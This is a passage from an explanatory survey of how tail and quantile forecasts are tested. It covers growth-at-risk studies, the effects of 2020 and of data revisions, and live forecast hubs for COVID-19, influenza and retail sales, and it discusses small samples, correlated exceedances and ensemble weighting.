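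Some results that contradict the full record may be right about their own window but not about the rest of the record. A bolder model could have a lower expected loss in a calm year and a higher one over two decades that include the financial crisis and the pandemic. In a simulation, the researcher can calculate the expected loss in each window and so separate bad luck from a real change. Market data don't allow this, so the contradiction rates of 18.4 and 21.1 percent are not pure error rates.

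Developers may also tune their models on a long record. Suppose a developer tries ten variants of a model, none truly better than the benchmark, with independent results. The chance that at least one looks significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a single variant. Variants of the same model usually give similar results, which lowers this chance, but developers may also try far more than ten.

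Coelho's interval study contains a mild case of this. For the four methods with a tuning parameter, he kept the setting with the best average score over the whole scored record. He therefore uses the comparisons to judge the tests, not to rank the methods. The choice also affects the check on the second half. A setting that did well over the whole record is likely to have done well in both halves, so the 90 percent agreement at the 99 percent level may be too high.

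Researchers can tune a model to the test data without running a search. A researcher who designs a risk model today knows how markets behaved in 2008 and 2020, and will probably reject a design that would have failed in those years. Fitting the model only to data from before each forecast doesn't remove the effect of that knowledge, because the researcher already used it to choose the model.

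## Tests on growth and inflation, where the record is short

Statistical offices publish growth figures four times a year, so it would take about 1,250 years to collect as many observations as there are in twenty years of daily share returns. Most tests of tail forecasts for growth use between 50 and 100 quarters, which contain one or two severe recessions. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether a pattern seen in one recession will hold in the next.

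### Growth-at-risk and financial conditions

Research on growth-at-risk took off with a regression by Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*. They predict each quantile of future growth from two variables:

quantile at level tau = a + b × current growth + c × financial conditions

The second variable is an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that combines more than a hundred measures of risk, credit and leverage, and is positive when financial conditions are tighter than average. The coefficients a, b and c differ by quantile level. c is large and negative at low levels and close to zero at high levels, so tighter conditions lower the 5th percentile of growth but hardly change the 95th.

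Liberty Street Economics (2018), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that tighter financial conditions go with both lower average growth and higher volatility. For example, if growth is normally distributed, its mean falls by 1 percentage point and its standard deviation rises by 0.6 points, the 95th percentile barely changes (−1 + 1.645 × 0.6 ≈ −0.01), while the 5th percentile falls by about 2 points.

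In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Hasenzagl, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues doubt that this pattern is of much use to forecasters. They tested a large set of financial and economic variables for thirteen advanced economies, in some tests using only the data available at each date. They call their overall conclusion "pessimistic" because features of the growth distribution other than its mean are poorly estimated. Lucrezia Reichlin, a co-author, gives the example of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which sometimes predicts recessions and sometimes doesn't, possibly because the relationship between financial markets and the economy changes over time.

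Christian Brownlees and André Souza (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk*. For 24 countries, they compared GARCH models, which use only past growth, with quantile regressions that use financial conditions and other risk measures. The two did about equally well, and the GARCH models were, if anything, more accurate.

Other researchers think the choice of financial variable matters. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, find that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, give little advance warning, but that the leverage of non-financial borrowers gives an early signal for the lower tail. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Financial Conditions Indices and Growth-at-Risk*, build a separate financial index for each quantile of US growth. Their indices forecast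 the distribution considerably better out of sample than competing models. But in their results leverage moves more with the median, which does not fit easily with the first paper's finding that it gives an early signal for the lower tail.

### Gains by block of levels

A test of the whole distribution can miss an improvement in one tail, so Ortiz and Rodrigo report their results separately for low, central and high quantile levels. They use 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure how much each new signal reduces the benchmark's quantile score.

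The signal that interests them most is an index of disagreement within the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang built it by training a neural network on the language of formal dissents, then using the network to score the minutes of every meeting for disagreement that did not show up in the vote. The table gives the percentage reduction in loss over the 70 targets, and a negative number means the signal made the forecasts worse.

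| Signal | Added to | Levels 0.05–0.25 | Levels 0.30–0.70 | Levels 0.75–0.95 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions | Growth and 123 series | 16.1% | −3.9% | −2.7% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement | Growth and 123 series | 0.0% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement | Growth, 123 series and financial conditions | 4.5% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

Financial conditions improve forecasts at low levels, as Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone said they would, but the score over all levels barely changes. The test window also favours a financial conditions index, because it opens with the financial crisis, the kind of recession that such an index should predict best. Large percentage changes at low levels can also be noise. When Ortiz and Rodrigo added the spread of the committee members' growth projections, the loss at low levels rose by 16 percent, but the change was not statistically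 distinguishable from zero.

The disagreement index mainly improves the central forecasts. Professional forecasters overpredicted growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the index was below its median, and underpredicted it by an average of 0.5 points when the index was above. The index therefore indicates whether the usual forecast will be too high or too low, and this information shifts the whole forecast distribution.

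The index improved forecasts at low levels only when the benchmark already included both the 123 series and financial conditions. Even then, it made the forecast 1.3 percent worse at level 0.05. The gains were 1.4 percent at 0.10, 0.6 percent at 0.15, 6.1 percent at 0.20 and 10.0 percent at 0.25. Only the last two are statistically significant, and Ortiz and Rodrigo do not claim that the index measures tail risk. In 70 quarters, a correct forecast at level 0.25 should have 17 or 18 outcomes below it, compared with three or four at level 0.05.

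### Tests chosen before the results

Ortiz and Rodrigo recorded their choices in dated documents before they generated any forecasts, to avoid picking a favourable test afterwards. Their two main tests score the disagreement index, one at all levels against the 123 series and the other at the low levels against the 123 series plus financial conditions.

The p-values were 0.007 and 0.006. Correcting for the testing of several signals raised them to 0.048 and 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Both tests are one-sided, meaning they test only for an improvement, and two-sided versions would not have passed after the correction.

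One of the checks they planned in advance failed. Their model shrinks the coefficients of the 123 series towards zero, but not the coefficient of the new signal. When they shrank that coefficient as strongly as the others, the gains fell from 4.1 to 0.03 percent and from 4.5 to 0.11 percent. They answer that a penalty suited to 123 overlapping series nearly erases any single variable. In the centre of the distribution, the shrunken coefficient kept 0.07 percent of its original size.

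Simple regressions without a penalty support their answer for the centre. In regressions on current growth, with or without financial conditions, the disagreement index reduced the central loss by about as much as in the large model. But it did not reduce the loss at the low quantile levels, so the result there depends on how the researchers built the model.

The number of quarters in which a signal helps is a poor measure of its value. At high levels, adding the disagreement index to the benchmark with financial conditions lowered the loss in 55 of 70 quarters, but the total gain was only 1.1 percent and was not significant.

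### Do a few episodes drive the gain?

Ortiz and Rodrigo expected the disagreement index to help most when the economy was hard to interpret. Before seeing results, they marked seven episodes covering 32 of the 70 targets, including the financial crisis, the euro crisis and the pandemic. The index reduced the loss over all levels by 3.7 percent inside these episodes and by 5.3 percent outside them. The difference is not significant, but it goes in the opposite direction from their prediction, and they conclude that ordinary quarters produce the gain.

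These percentages don't show how much larger the losses were in the episodes. For the two figures to average to the overall 4.1 percent, the 32 targets must account for about three quarters of the benchmark's total loss. About two thirds of the total gain, measured in loss rather than percentages, therefore came from the episodes, and a cumulative loss curve would have risen about 2.4 times as fast during them as in the other quarters. The rise still isn't a single jump, because the gain in the five targets of the financial crisis was only 0.07 percent, and the gain in the centre was positive in all seven episodes.

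Dropping the three targets that end in the first three quarters of 2020 lowers the disagreement index's overall gain only from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, but raises that of financial conditions from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. Financial conditions were loose in 2019, so they probably made the collapse look less likely.

Leaving out three targets doesn't remove the pandemic entirely. The targets overlap, so the collapse in the second quarter of 2020 also enters the targets that end in the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, which stay in the sample. The target that ends in the second quarter of 2021 also stays, and it contains the rebound without the collapse.

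The gain at low quantile levels depends more on a few quarters. When Ortiz and Rodrigo added professional forecasters' predictions to the benchmark, the disagreement index still reduced the loss at these levels by 5.2 percent. But ten targets accounted for nine tenths of this gain, and the target ending in 2008 accounted for half of it. The one-sided p-value was 0.15, which corresponds to a Diebold–Mariano statistic of about 1, similar to that of a record with a single jump.

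At low levels, with the data available at the time, the disagreement index reduced the loss by 4.1 percent and the spread of professional forecasts reduced it by 4.8 percent. Only the smaller gain is significant, because the larger one was less steady and its confidence interval is three times as wide. There was no significant difference between the two signals in a direct comparison, so the evidence does not show that disagreement within the committee is the better predictor.

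### Curves that separate in 2011

*Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk* (Korobilis and Schröder, 2023) plots cumulative quantile scores for forecasts of inflation and industrial production in nine euro-area countries. The forecasts are for one month ahead, at quantile levels 0.1 and 0.9, and run from January 2011 to late 2022. Each curve adds up one model's losses, so a lower curve is better, and a change in the gap between two curves shows which model is gaining.

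The comparison covers four models. The simplest predicts each country's quantiles from that country's past values, and the second adds four global variables, including an index of American financial conditions. The other two are these same models with added factors that summarise the quantiles of all nine countries.

For inflation, the shared factors clearly lowered the loss, and the model with both factors and global variables did best. For industrial production, the factors alone barely lowered the loss in most countries, but adding the global variables to the factors did lower it. In models of a single country, the global variables seemed useless. Korobilis and Schröder conclude that the pessimistic findings of *When Is Growth at Risk?* may apply only to models that treat each country separately.

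The curves are also a reason for caution, because in many cases the largest gains came in 2011, during the euro debt crisis. Where the curves run parallel afterwards, a test starting in 2012 would find little difference between the models. Over 143 months, about 14 outcomes per country should fall below a correct forecast at level 0.1, and the debt crisis affected several of the countries at once.

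At longer horizons no model was clearly the best, although the simplest was always the worst. Korobilis and Schröder also compared their full model with a version that assumes symmetric, normally distributed errors. One month ahead, the full model did significantly better for inflation in all nine countries at both levels, and for industrial production in five countries at level 0.1 and seven at level 0.9. Twelve months ahead, the version with normal errors had the lower loss for industrial production at level 0.9 in five of the nine countries.

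The paper also shows both models' distributions for January 2022, when inflation was surging, and judges its own model's more plausible given what happened next. This is a weak argument, because the month was chosen in hindsight and one extreme outcome tends to favour whichever forecast was more extreme.

### How 2020 changed the rankings

A single quarter can make up a large part of a model's total loss. Suppose a forecaster expects annualised quarterly growth to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The expected CRPS is 1.4 in an ordinary quarter. If growth comes in 30 points below the centre, as it roughly did in several countries in 2020, the CRPS is 28.6, about twenty times as much. In a test of 55 quarters, this would be over 25% of the total.

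Kobayashi and colleagues tested growth forecasts for 18 countries from the start of 2010 to the third quarter of 2023. They compared three simple quantile models, fitted separately for each country, with a benchmark that uses regression trees and data from all the countries. They also tested two ways of combining the four models' forecasts with weights that change over time. One sets the weights separately for each country, and the other shares information about the weights across countries.

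The table shows each method's total CRPS over all countries divided by the benchmark's, so values below 1 are better than the benchmark.

| Method | One-quarter growth | Four-quarter growth |
|---|---|---|
| Combination with shared information | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Combination country by country | 1.030 | 0.897 |
| Simple model 1 | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Simple model 2 | 1.077 | 0.870 |
| Simple model 3 | 1.034 | 0.798 |

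All the methods were much less accurate in 2020. For one-quarter growth, the simple models had beaten the benchmark for most of the 2010s, but by 2023 they were 3 to 8 percent behind it. The country-by-country combination was second best for most of the period before 2020, then fell behind some of the models it combines.

A large loss that the models share moves a ratio of cumulative losses towards 1, but it can't push the ratio from below 1 to above it. The simple models therefore did have a higher cumulative loss than the benchmark. One likely reason is that their forecasts are linear in the previous quarter's growth, so a collapse of 30 points led to extreme forecasts for the quarter of the rebound. The simple model that uses two past quarters instead of one had the worst final score for one-quarter growth.

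The combination with shared information had the lowest loss in 15 of the 18 countries for one-quarter growth, though in the United States its ratio was 0.999. Kobayashi and colleagues emphasise how well it performed during the pandemic. For four-quarter growth, it had performed about as well as the simple models in the individual countries before 2020, so its advantage over them comes mostly from one episode. Kobayashi and colleagues also set the weights to change quickly to help the method adapt, which is an easier choice to make after seeing 2020.

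### Thirty-three countries, but few separate crises

Researchers often pool countries to get more observations of extreme outcomes. Huber, Poon and Zhu (2026), in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk*, forecast growth one quarter ahead for 33 countries, using temperature shocks and economic variables. Over the 95 quarters from 2000 to the third quarter of 2023, their model reduced the average quantile score at levels 0.01 to 0.10 by 34 percent compared with separate regressions for each country, and it did better in every country.

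The test covers 3,135 country-quarters, and about 157 outcomes should fall below correct forecasts at level 0.05. But the most severe of these cluster in the global recessions of 2008–09 and 2020, with fewer from the 2001 slowdown, the euro crisis and national crises. If two equal jumps produced the whole gain, the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the average across countries would be about 1.4, which is not significant. The main comparison has no significance test and no version without 2020. The same shocks hit most countries, so wins in all 33 countries are far from 33 separate confirmations.

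Most of the gain seems to come from a common factor in the model that moves growth in all countries at once. The full model's loss is on average 0.70 times that of the same model without this factor. Since the full model's loss is 0.66 times that of the separate regressions, the reduced model can be only slightly better than they are. The result therefore depends heavily on how the factor behaved in a few global shocks.

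The benchmark is also weak at the lowest quantile levels. Each country regression has eight coefficients, and the first forecasts use 82 quarters of data. On average, fewer than one of those quarters should fall below a correct 1 percent quantile, so the regression mostly fits noise in the estimation sample. This would explain why the panel model reduces loss by an average of 51 percent at level 0.01 but only 26 percent at level 0.10, and why the reduction reaches 92 percent for Spain at level 0.01. In Australia, however, the panel model's loss at level 0.01 was twice the benchmark's.

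The comparison shows that pooling countries gives much better estimates than fitting a separate 1 percent quantile to each short series. It doesn't show that temperature helps predict recessions, because both models use the same temperature data. A stronger benchmark, such as a GARCH model or a quantile regression with only one or two predictors, would show how much of the 34 percent remains.

### Data revisions

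To check whether later data revisions had helped their forecasts, Ortiz and Rodrigo rebuilt their 123 series from the versions available at each date and compared the results.

| Disagreement index added to | Levels | Gain with current data | Gain with data available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 series | All | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| 123 series | 0.30–0.70 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 123 series and financial conditions | 0.05–0.25 | 5.1% | 4.1% |

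The gain in the centre hardly changes. At low levels it falls by a percentage point, but it recovers to 4.9 percent when current growth also comes from the old data. The 5.1 percent figure differs from the 4.5 percent in the main results only because Ortiz and Rodrigo left out series they could not reconstruct for each date. At low levels, reasonable choices about data therefore move the result by half a point to a point, and 70 overlapping targets are too few to tell whether such changes are real.

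All these versions score the forecasts against the latest estimate of growth rather than the first one published. That is sensible if users care about what happened to the economy, but forecasts of the first announcement would need a different test.

Old versions of the data also don't help if a predictor did not exist yet. Tsang and Yang published their disagreement index in 2025, so no forecaster could have used it during the financial crisis, although the minutes were public. An index of supply-chain pressure, one of Korobilis and Schröder's global variables, first appeared in 2022, and they downloaded all their data in March 2023. Such tests can show that the information was available, but not that anybody would have known to use it.

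### A longer record from a different economy

A longer sample includes more recessions. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, forecast American growth over the next four quarters for every quarter from 1895 to 2016, using a measure of financial stress drawn from historical newspapers. They compare the method of *Vulnerable Growth*, which fits a flexible bell-shaped curve to four estimated quantiles, with a new method that also lets financial conditions change how heavy the tails are.

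In 488 quarters, about 24 outcomes should fall below the forecast 5th percentile and another 24 above the forecast 95th. With the older method, 16 outcomes fell outside in one tail and 11 in the other. With the new method, the counts were 26 and 22. The paper's text and table differ on which count belongs to which tail, but the totals are 27 for the older method and 48 for the new one, against an expected 49.

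The difference is suggestive, but not enough to reject the older method, because the four-quarter targets overlap. If the 488 overlapping targets count as about 122 independent ones, by the same rough formula as before, then 27 outcomes outside the range is about 1.6 standard deviations below the expected number. The comparison also uses counts of exceedances, not scores.

American growth was very volatile until 1945 and much steadier afterwards. The older method gave ranges of similar width in both periods, and after 1970 growth almost never fell outside them, although it should have done so in about 19 of the 188 quarters. The new method's ranges became narrower after the war, which is better evidence in its favour than the total count. The first forecasts are of little use for either method, since in 1895 the models had only eight quarters of data.

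A longer history can also make forecasts worse if the economy has changed. When Ortiz and Rodrigo began their estimation sample in 1986 instead of 1973, leaving out a more volatile period, the gain from the disagreement index across all quantile levels rose from 4.1 to 5.8 percent. At low levels, against the benchmark with financial conditions, it rose from 4.5 to 6.1 percent.

A short, stable test window can leave out high inflation entirely. Pfarrhofer marks the highest and lowest tenths of American inflation figures since 1948. Most of the highest date from the late 1970s and early 1980s. From 1987 to the end of his data in 2020, every extreme figure was a low one, with a minimum of −9.3 percent during the 2007–09 recession. In Britain, all the highest figures came between 1975 and 1990. A test of upper-tail inflation forecasts on American data from 1988 to 2020 would therefore have covered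 33 years with no period of high inflation, immediately before the surge of 2021 and 2022.

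## Forecasts scored as they were issued

Hindsight can affect even a careful test on past data. In a live test, forecasters submit their quantiles by a deadline, before the outcome happens, so nobody can tune a model to that outcome.

### What a deadline rules out, and what it costs

Live forecasters must use the data as they stand on the day, errors included. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ohio. On 15 February 2021, the state's data contained a large spike in reported deaths, and some teams issued extreme forecasts. A week later, the published data showed the same deaths spread over earlier dates. A test on the revised data would not have exposed the models to the spike.

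The deadline also limits the choice of model. Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to forecast* that moving the forecast origin through old data imitates a live test only imperfectly, because researchers choose their methods knowing the whole series and without time pressure. The organisers of a live test can also announce the targets, the score and the scored period beforehand, which stops anyone from picking a favourable sample.

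The main drawback is time, since a live test of 100 weeks takes 100 weeks. Forecasters also join, leave and change their methods during the test, so a team's average score may cover several different models. In Australia's official COVID-19 forecasts, the first Omicron wave was the only period when all four teams contributed, and the combined forecast also did worst then. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* therefore draws no conclusion about whether the fourth team helped.

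### COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts in April 2020. Each team submitted 23 quantiles for the number of deaths in each state in each of the next four weeks. From July 2020 the Hub's own forecast, the ensemble, was the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile level. By May 2022 the archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

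Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the 28 models that submitted forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They used the weighted interval score and compared each model with a baseline that predicts last week's number again, with a range based on past weekly changes. In the table, models with a relative score below 1 did better than the baseline.

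| Model | Relative score | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Outcomes inside 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% | 22% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes came within five percentage points of the correct coverage at the 95 percent level. Most of the others were overconfident.

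A good score did not guarantee accurate tail forecasts. Outcomes fell outside the 95 percent intervals of USC-SI_kJalpha 48 percent of the time, almost ten times as often as they should, yet the model scored 25 percent better than the baseline. It did well at the central levels, which contribute most of the weighted interval score. But a hospital that treated the ends of its intervals as the best and worst cases would have been wrong about half the time. In contrast, epiforecasts-ensemble1 had much better coverage but by far the worst score, probably because of a few extreme forecasts, since coverage counts a huge miss the same as a narrow one.

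### Rankings from wave to wave

Cramer and colleagues divided the 79 weeks into four phases, each containing one wave of deaths. The most accurate model varied by phase, and only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes ranked in the top three in three of the four phases. Every model had the best forecast for at least one combination of state, week and horizon. The ensemble had the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the better half more than three quarters of the time.

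Some models ranked mostly near the top or the bottom. They issued narrow intervals, which score very well when the outcome lands close to the forecast and badly when it doesn't. These models would have looked excellent if they had been scored only over a short, quiet period.

Forecasts were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while deaths fell. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than 80 percent of outcomes. The ensemble's worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models beat it.

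Influenza forecasts show similar changes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a project called FluSight, in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions at the same 23 levels. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that the model MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was slightly worse than the baseline in the first season, with a relative score of 1.02, and the best model in the second, with 0.61. The ensemble fell from second place to fifth. Only CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble in both seasons.

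The ensemble's outer quantiles were too narrow in both seasons, especially at longer horizons. In 2022–23, its 95 percent intervals contained 86 percent of outcomes one week ahead and 78 percent four weeks ahead. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that the ensemble's 90 percent intervals contained 86 percent of outcomes in 2023–24, when it ranked eighth of 32 models, and 76 percent in 2024–25, when it ranked twentieth of 42.

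Part of the problem may be how the ensemble combines forecasts. Suppose one team expects about 100 admissions and another about 300, each give or take 20. Combining their quantiles gives about 200, give or take 20, which neither team believes. Averaging their probabilities gives a wide distribution that includes both possibilities. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares the methods on two influenza seasons. The 95 percent intervals from averaged probabilities contained 96 percent of outcomes, while those from the median of the quantiles contained 81 percent. Averaging probabilities also improved the average score from 37.7 to 34.4.

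Many new methods enter these comparisons only after the season ends. *Generative diffusion models* presents Influpaint, a neural network that would have ranked fifth in 2023–24 and eighth in 2024–25 under the best settings. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because Influpaint produced its forecasts retrospectively, while the other models forecast live. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* also tests its AI-written models on COVID-19 admissions retrospectively. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) calls live hub forecasting the gold standard but tests its method by adjusting archived Hub forecasts. These results are useful, but they should be classed as tests on past data.

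### When forecasts are missing

Few teams submit every forecast, so the hubs use the pairwise comparison mentioned earlier. For models A and B, the evaluator calculates

ratio = A's average score / B's average score

using only the forecasts that both submitted. A's overall rating is the geometric mean of its ratios against all the models, including a ratio of 1 against itself. Dividing this by the baseline's rating gives the relative score.

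Suppose a test has ten calm weeks and ten weeks in a severe wave. The baseline scores 1 in each calm week and 10 in each wave week, while model B scores 0.8 and 8. Model A scores 0.9 in each calm week and submits nothing during the wave. The raw averages are 5.5 for the baseline, 4.4 for B and 0.9 for A, which makes A look far better. The pairwise method gives relative scores of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, correctly ranking B first.

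The method assumes that a model would have done about as well, relative to its rivals, in the weeks it skipped as in the weeks it forecast. If A would have scored 20 in each wave week, its ratio to the baseline over the full test would be 1.9, but its relative score is still 0.9. This is a serious weakness for tail forecasts, because the missing weeks may be the ones with the exceedances.

Evaluators require a minimum share of forecasts from each model. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that submitted at least 50 percent of the forecasts. The COVID-19 evaluation required forecasts for 60 percent of weeks, and the influenza evaluation required 75 percent of the requested forecasts. Such rules make the comparison fairer but exclude teams that joined late, and the models that remain may not be typical.

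### Choosing models by their recent record

If some models are consistently better than others, an ensemble should give them more weight. Ray and colleagues tested this with Hub forecasts. Their trained ensemble selected the ten models with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score). A larger θ favours the best models more strongly, and they re-estimated θ every week. The untrained alternative was the unweighted median of all the models' forecasts.

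During development, which ended in April 2021, trained ensembles beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then stopped changing their methods and tested them on forecasts issued from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better than the median for deaths but worse for cases.

For deaths, two models did well throughout. The trained ensemble beat the median in nearly every week, so the cumulative difference between their losses would have grown steadily. The Hub adopted the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021.

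Forecasts from the best model for cases stopped in June 2021, and much of the trained ensemble's weight moved to a model called Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted further growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst score. The ensemble raised Karlen-pypm's weight just as that model's forecasts were getting worse. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

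Ray and colleagues also calculated which weights would have been best each week. These weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even a correct ranking of recent performance does little to predict performance in the following weeks. Limiting any model's weight to 20 or 30 percent would have improved the case forecasts considerably, and the Hub introduced a 30 percent limit in January 2022. But Ray and colleagues found this limit after seeing the failures, and they warn that it has not been tested prospectively.

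Ray and colleagues found that in Europe the trained ensembles did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used a year of forecasts for five European countries to build ensembles from the three, five, eight or ten models that had done best over the previous four weeks. On average, these ensembles did about as well as one using all the models. Adding more models did help, with the largest gains usually coming between two and four models.

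Frutos, Hines and colleagues applied the weighting method to three seasons of archived influenza forecasts (*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, 2026). The table shows scores for national admissions relative to the plain median, so values below 1 mean that training improved the score.

| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
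|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trained on 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, trained on 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, trained on 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, trained on 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, trained on 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, trained on 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No version beat the plain median in all three seasons. Compared with the median, the weighted mean trained on two weeks was more than twice as bad in the first season and 20 percent better in the third. Results were steadier for state forecasts, where both versions trained on two weeks beat the median every season, by 2 to 13 percent. Frutos and colleagues still suggest keeping the plain median until one method performs best more consistently, which is reasonable after three seasons with 14 to 23 scored weeks each.

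### Can many series replace many days?

Scoring 50 states at once gives a hub more exceedances, but they are less informative than their number suggests because misses tend to come together, as they do in growth forecasts for many countries. In 79 weeks, one state should have about two outcomes above a correct 0.975 quantile, while 50 states should have about 99. In 2022–23, outcomes in two or three of the 52 states and territories should have fallen outside FluSight's 95 percent intervals each week. In the worst week for the one-week-ahead intervals, about 37 did, and in the worst week for the four-week-ahead intervals, about 44 did. In some other weeks, none did.

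The M5 uncertainty competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues held in 2020, used pooling on a much larger scale. Teams forecast daily sales at the retailer Walmart at nine quantile levels, from 0.005 to 0.995, for 42,840 series. The test covered 28 days in 2016, so it wasn't live, but the organisers kept the results hidden until the teams had submitted.

In a single series, outcomes are expected to exceed a correct 0.995 quantile only 0.14 times in 28 days. The competition had 30,490 series for single products in single stores, and its other series were totals of these. The 30,490 series together provide about 854,000 daily outcomes and up to 4,300 expected exceedances.

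How much these are worth depends on how often they happen on the same days. If exceedances in any two series on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then *n* series provide as much information about the average exceedance rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent series. However large *n* is, this can't exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,490 series are worth about 100 independent ones. Over 28 days they would provide about 2,800 independent outcomes and 14 expected exceedances, instead of 4,300. That is fewer than the 25 that the Diebold–Mariano test needed in most of Coelho's simulations.

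Testing on many series still helps find errors that recur across them. If a model sets the upper quantile too low for slow-selling products, 30,000 series can reveal the error within a month. Those series can't show how the model would handle Christmas or a recession, because the 28 test days, in May and June, included neither.

Bosse and colleagues warn that tests which treat correlated forecasts as independent find too many significant differences. They suggest first averaging the scores of all forecasts made on the same date. This reduces the Hub's 3,950 combinations of state and week to 79 weekly averages, but averages from neighbouring weeks are still correlated because they cover much of the same wave.

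### Fourteen weeks in Karlsruhe

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran a much smaller live test as a university course between October 2021 and February 2022. Each Wednesday, students forecast the 0.025, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.975 quantiles of the German share index DAX, and of the temperature and wind speed at a Berlin weather station, at five horizons for each variable. The test lasted 14 weeks for the DAX and 13 for the weather, because the weather station originally chosen stopped reporting in the first week. Bracher, Koster and colleagues had 199 outcomes to score.

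Thirteen outcomes were enough to expose a very bad forecast. The wind benchmark took its quantiles directly from the German weather service's simulations, and its 95 percent intervals contained at most eight of the 13 outcomes at every horizon. A correct interval would contain so few about three times in 10,000. The intervals from the average of the students' forecasts contained between 85 and 100 percent of outcomes, depending on the horizon, and the average scored better than the benchmark.

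The results for the DAX were much less conclusive. The benchmark used the quantiles of the last 1,000 days' returns, and most students scored worse. But over 14 weeks, a correct 95 percent interval is expected to miss only 0.7 times at each horizon, and has a 49 percent chance of never missing. An interval that covers only 90 percent has a 23 percent chance of never missing. Each week's five horizons start on the same Wednesday, so combining them doesn't provide five times the information.

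The organisers also tested the stability of the overall ranking by resampling the weeks 10,000 times. The winner came first in 48.5 percent of the resamples, and either the winner or the runner-up came first in more than 80 percent. Ten of the 21 forecasters never came first. Bracher, Koster and colleagues find this reassuring, and it suggests that the strongest and weakest entries differed in skill.

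But the ranking combines all five quantile levels and gives the weather twice as much weight as the DAX, so it is weak evidence of who forecast the tails of share returns best. The students could see an updated leader board after every round, and naming a winner early would have required an anytime-valid procedure. The last submission was on 9 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and share prices fell sharply, so the record contains no crisis.
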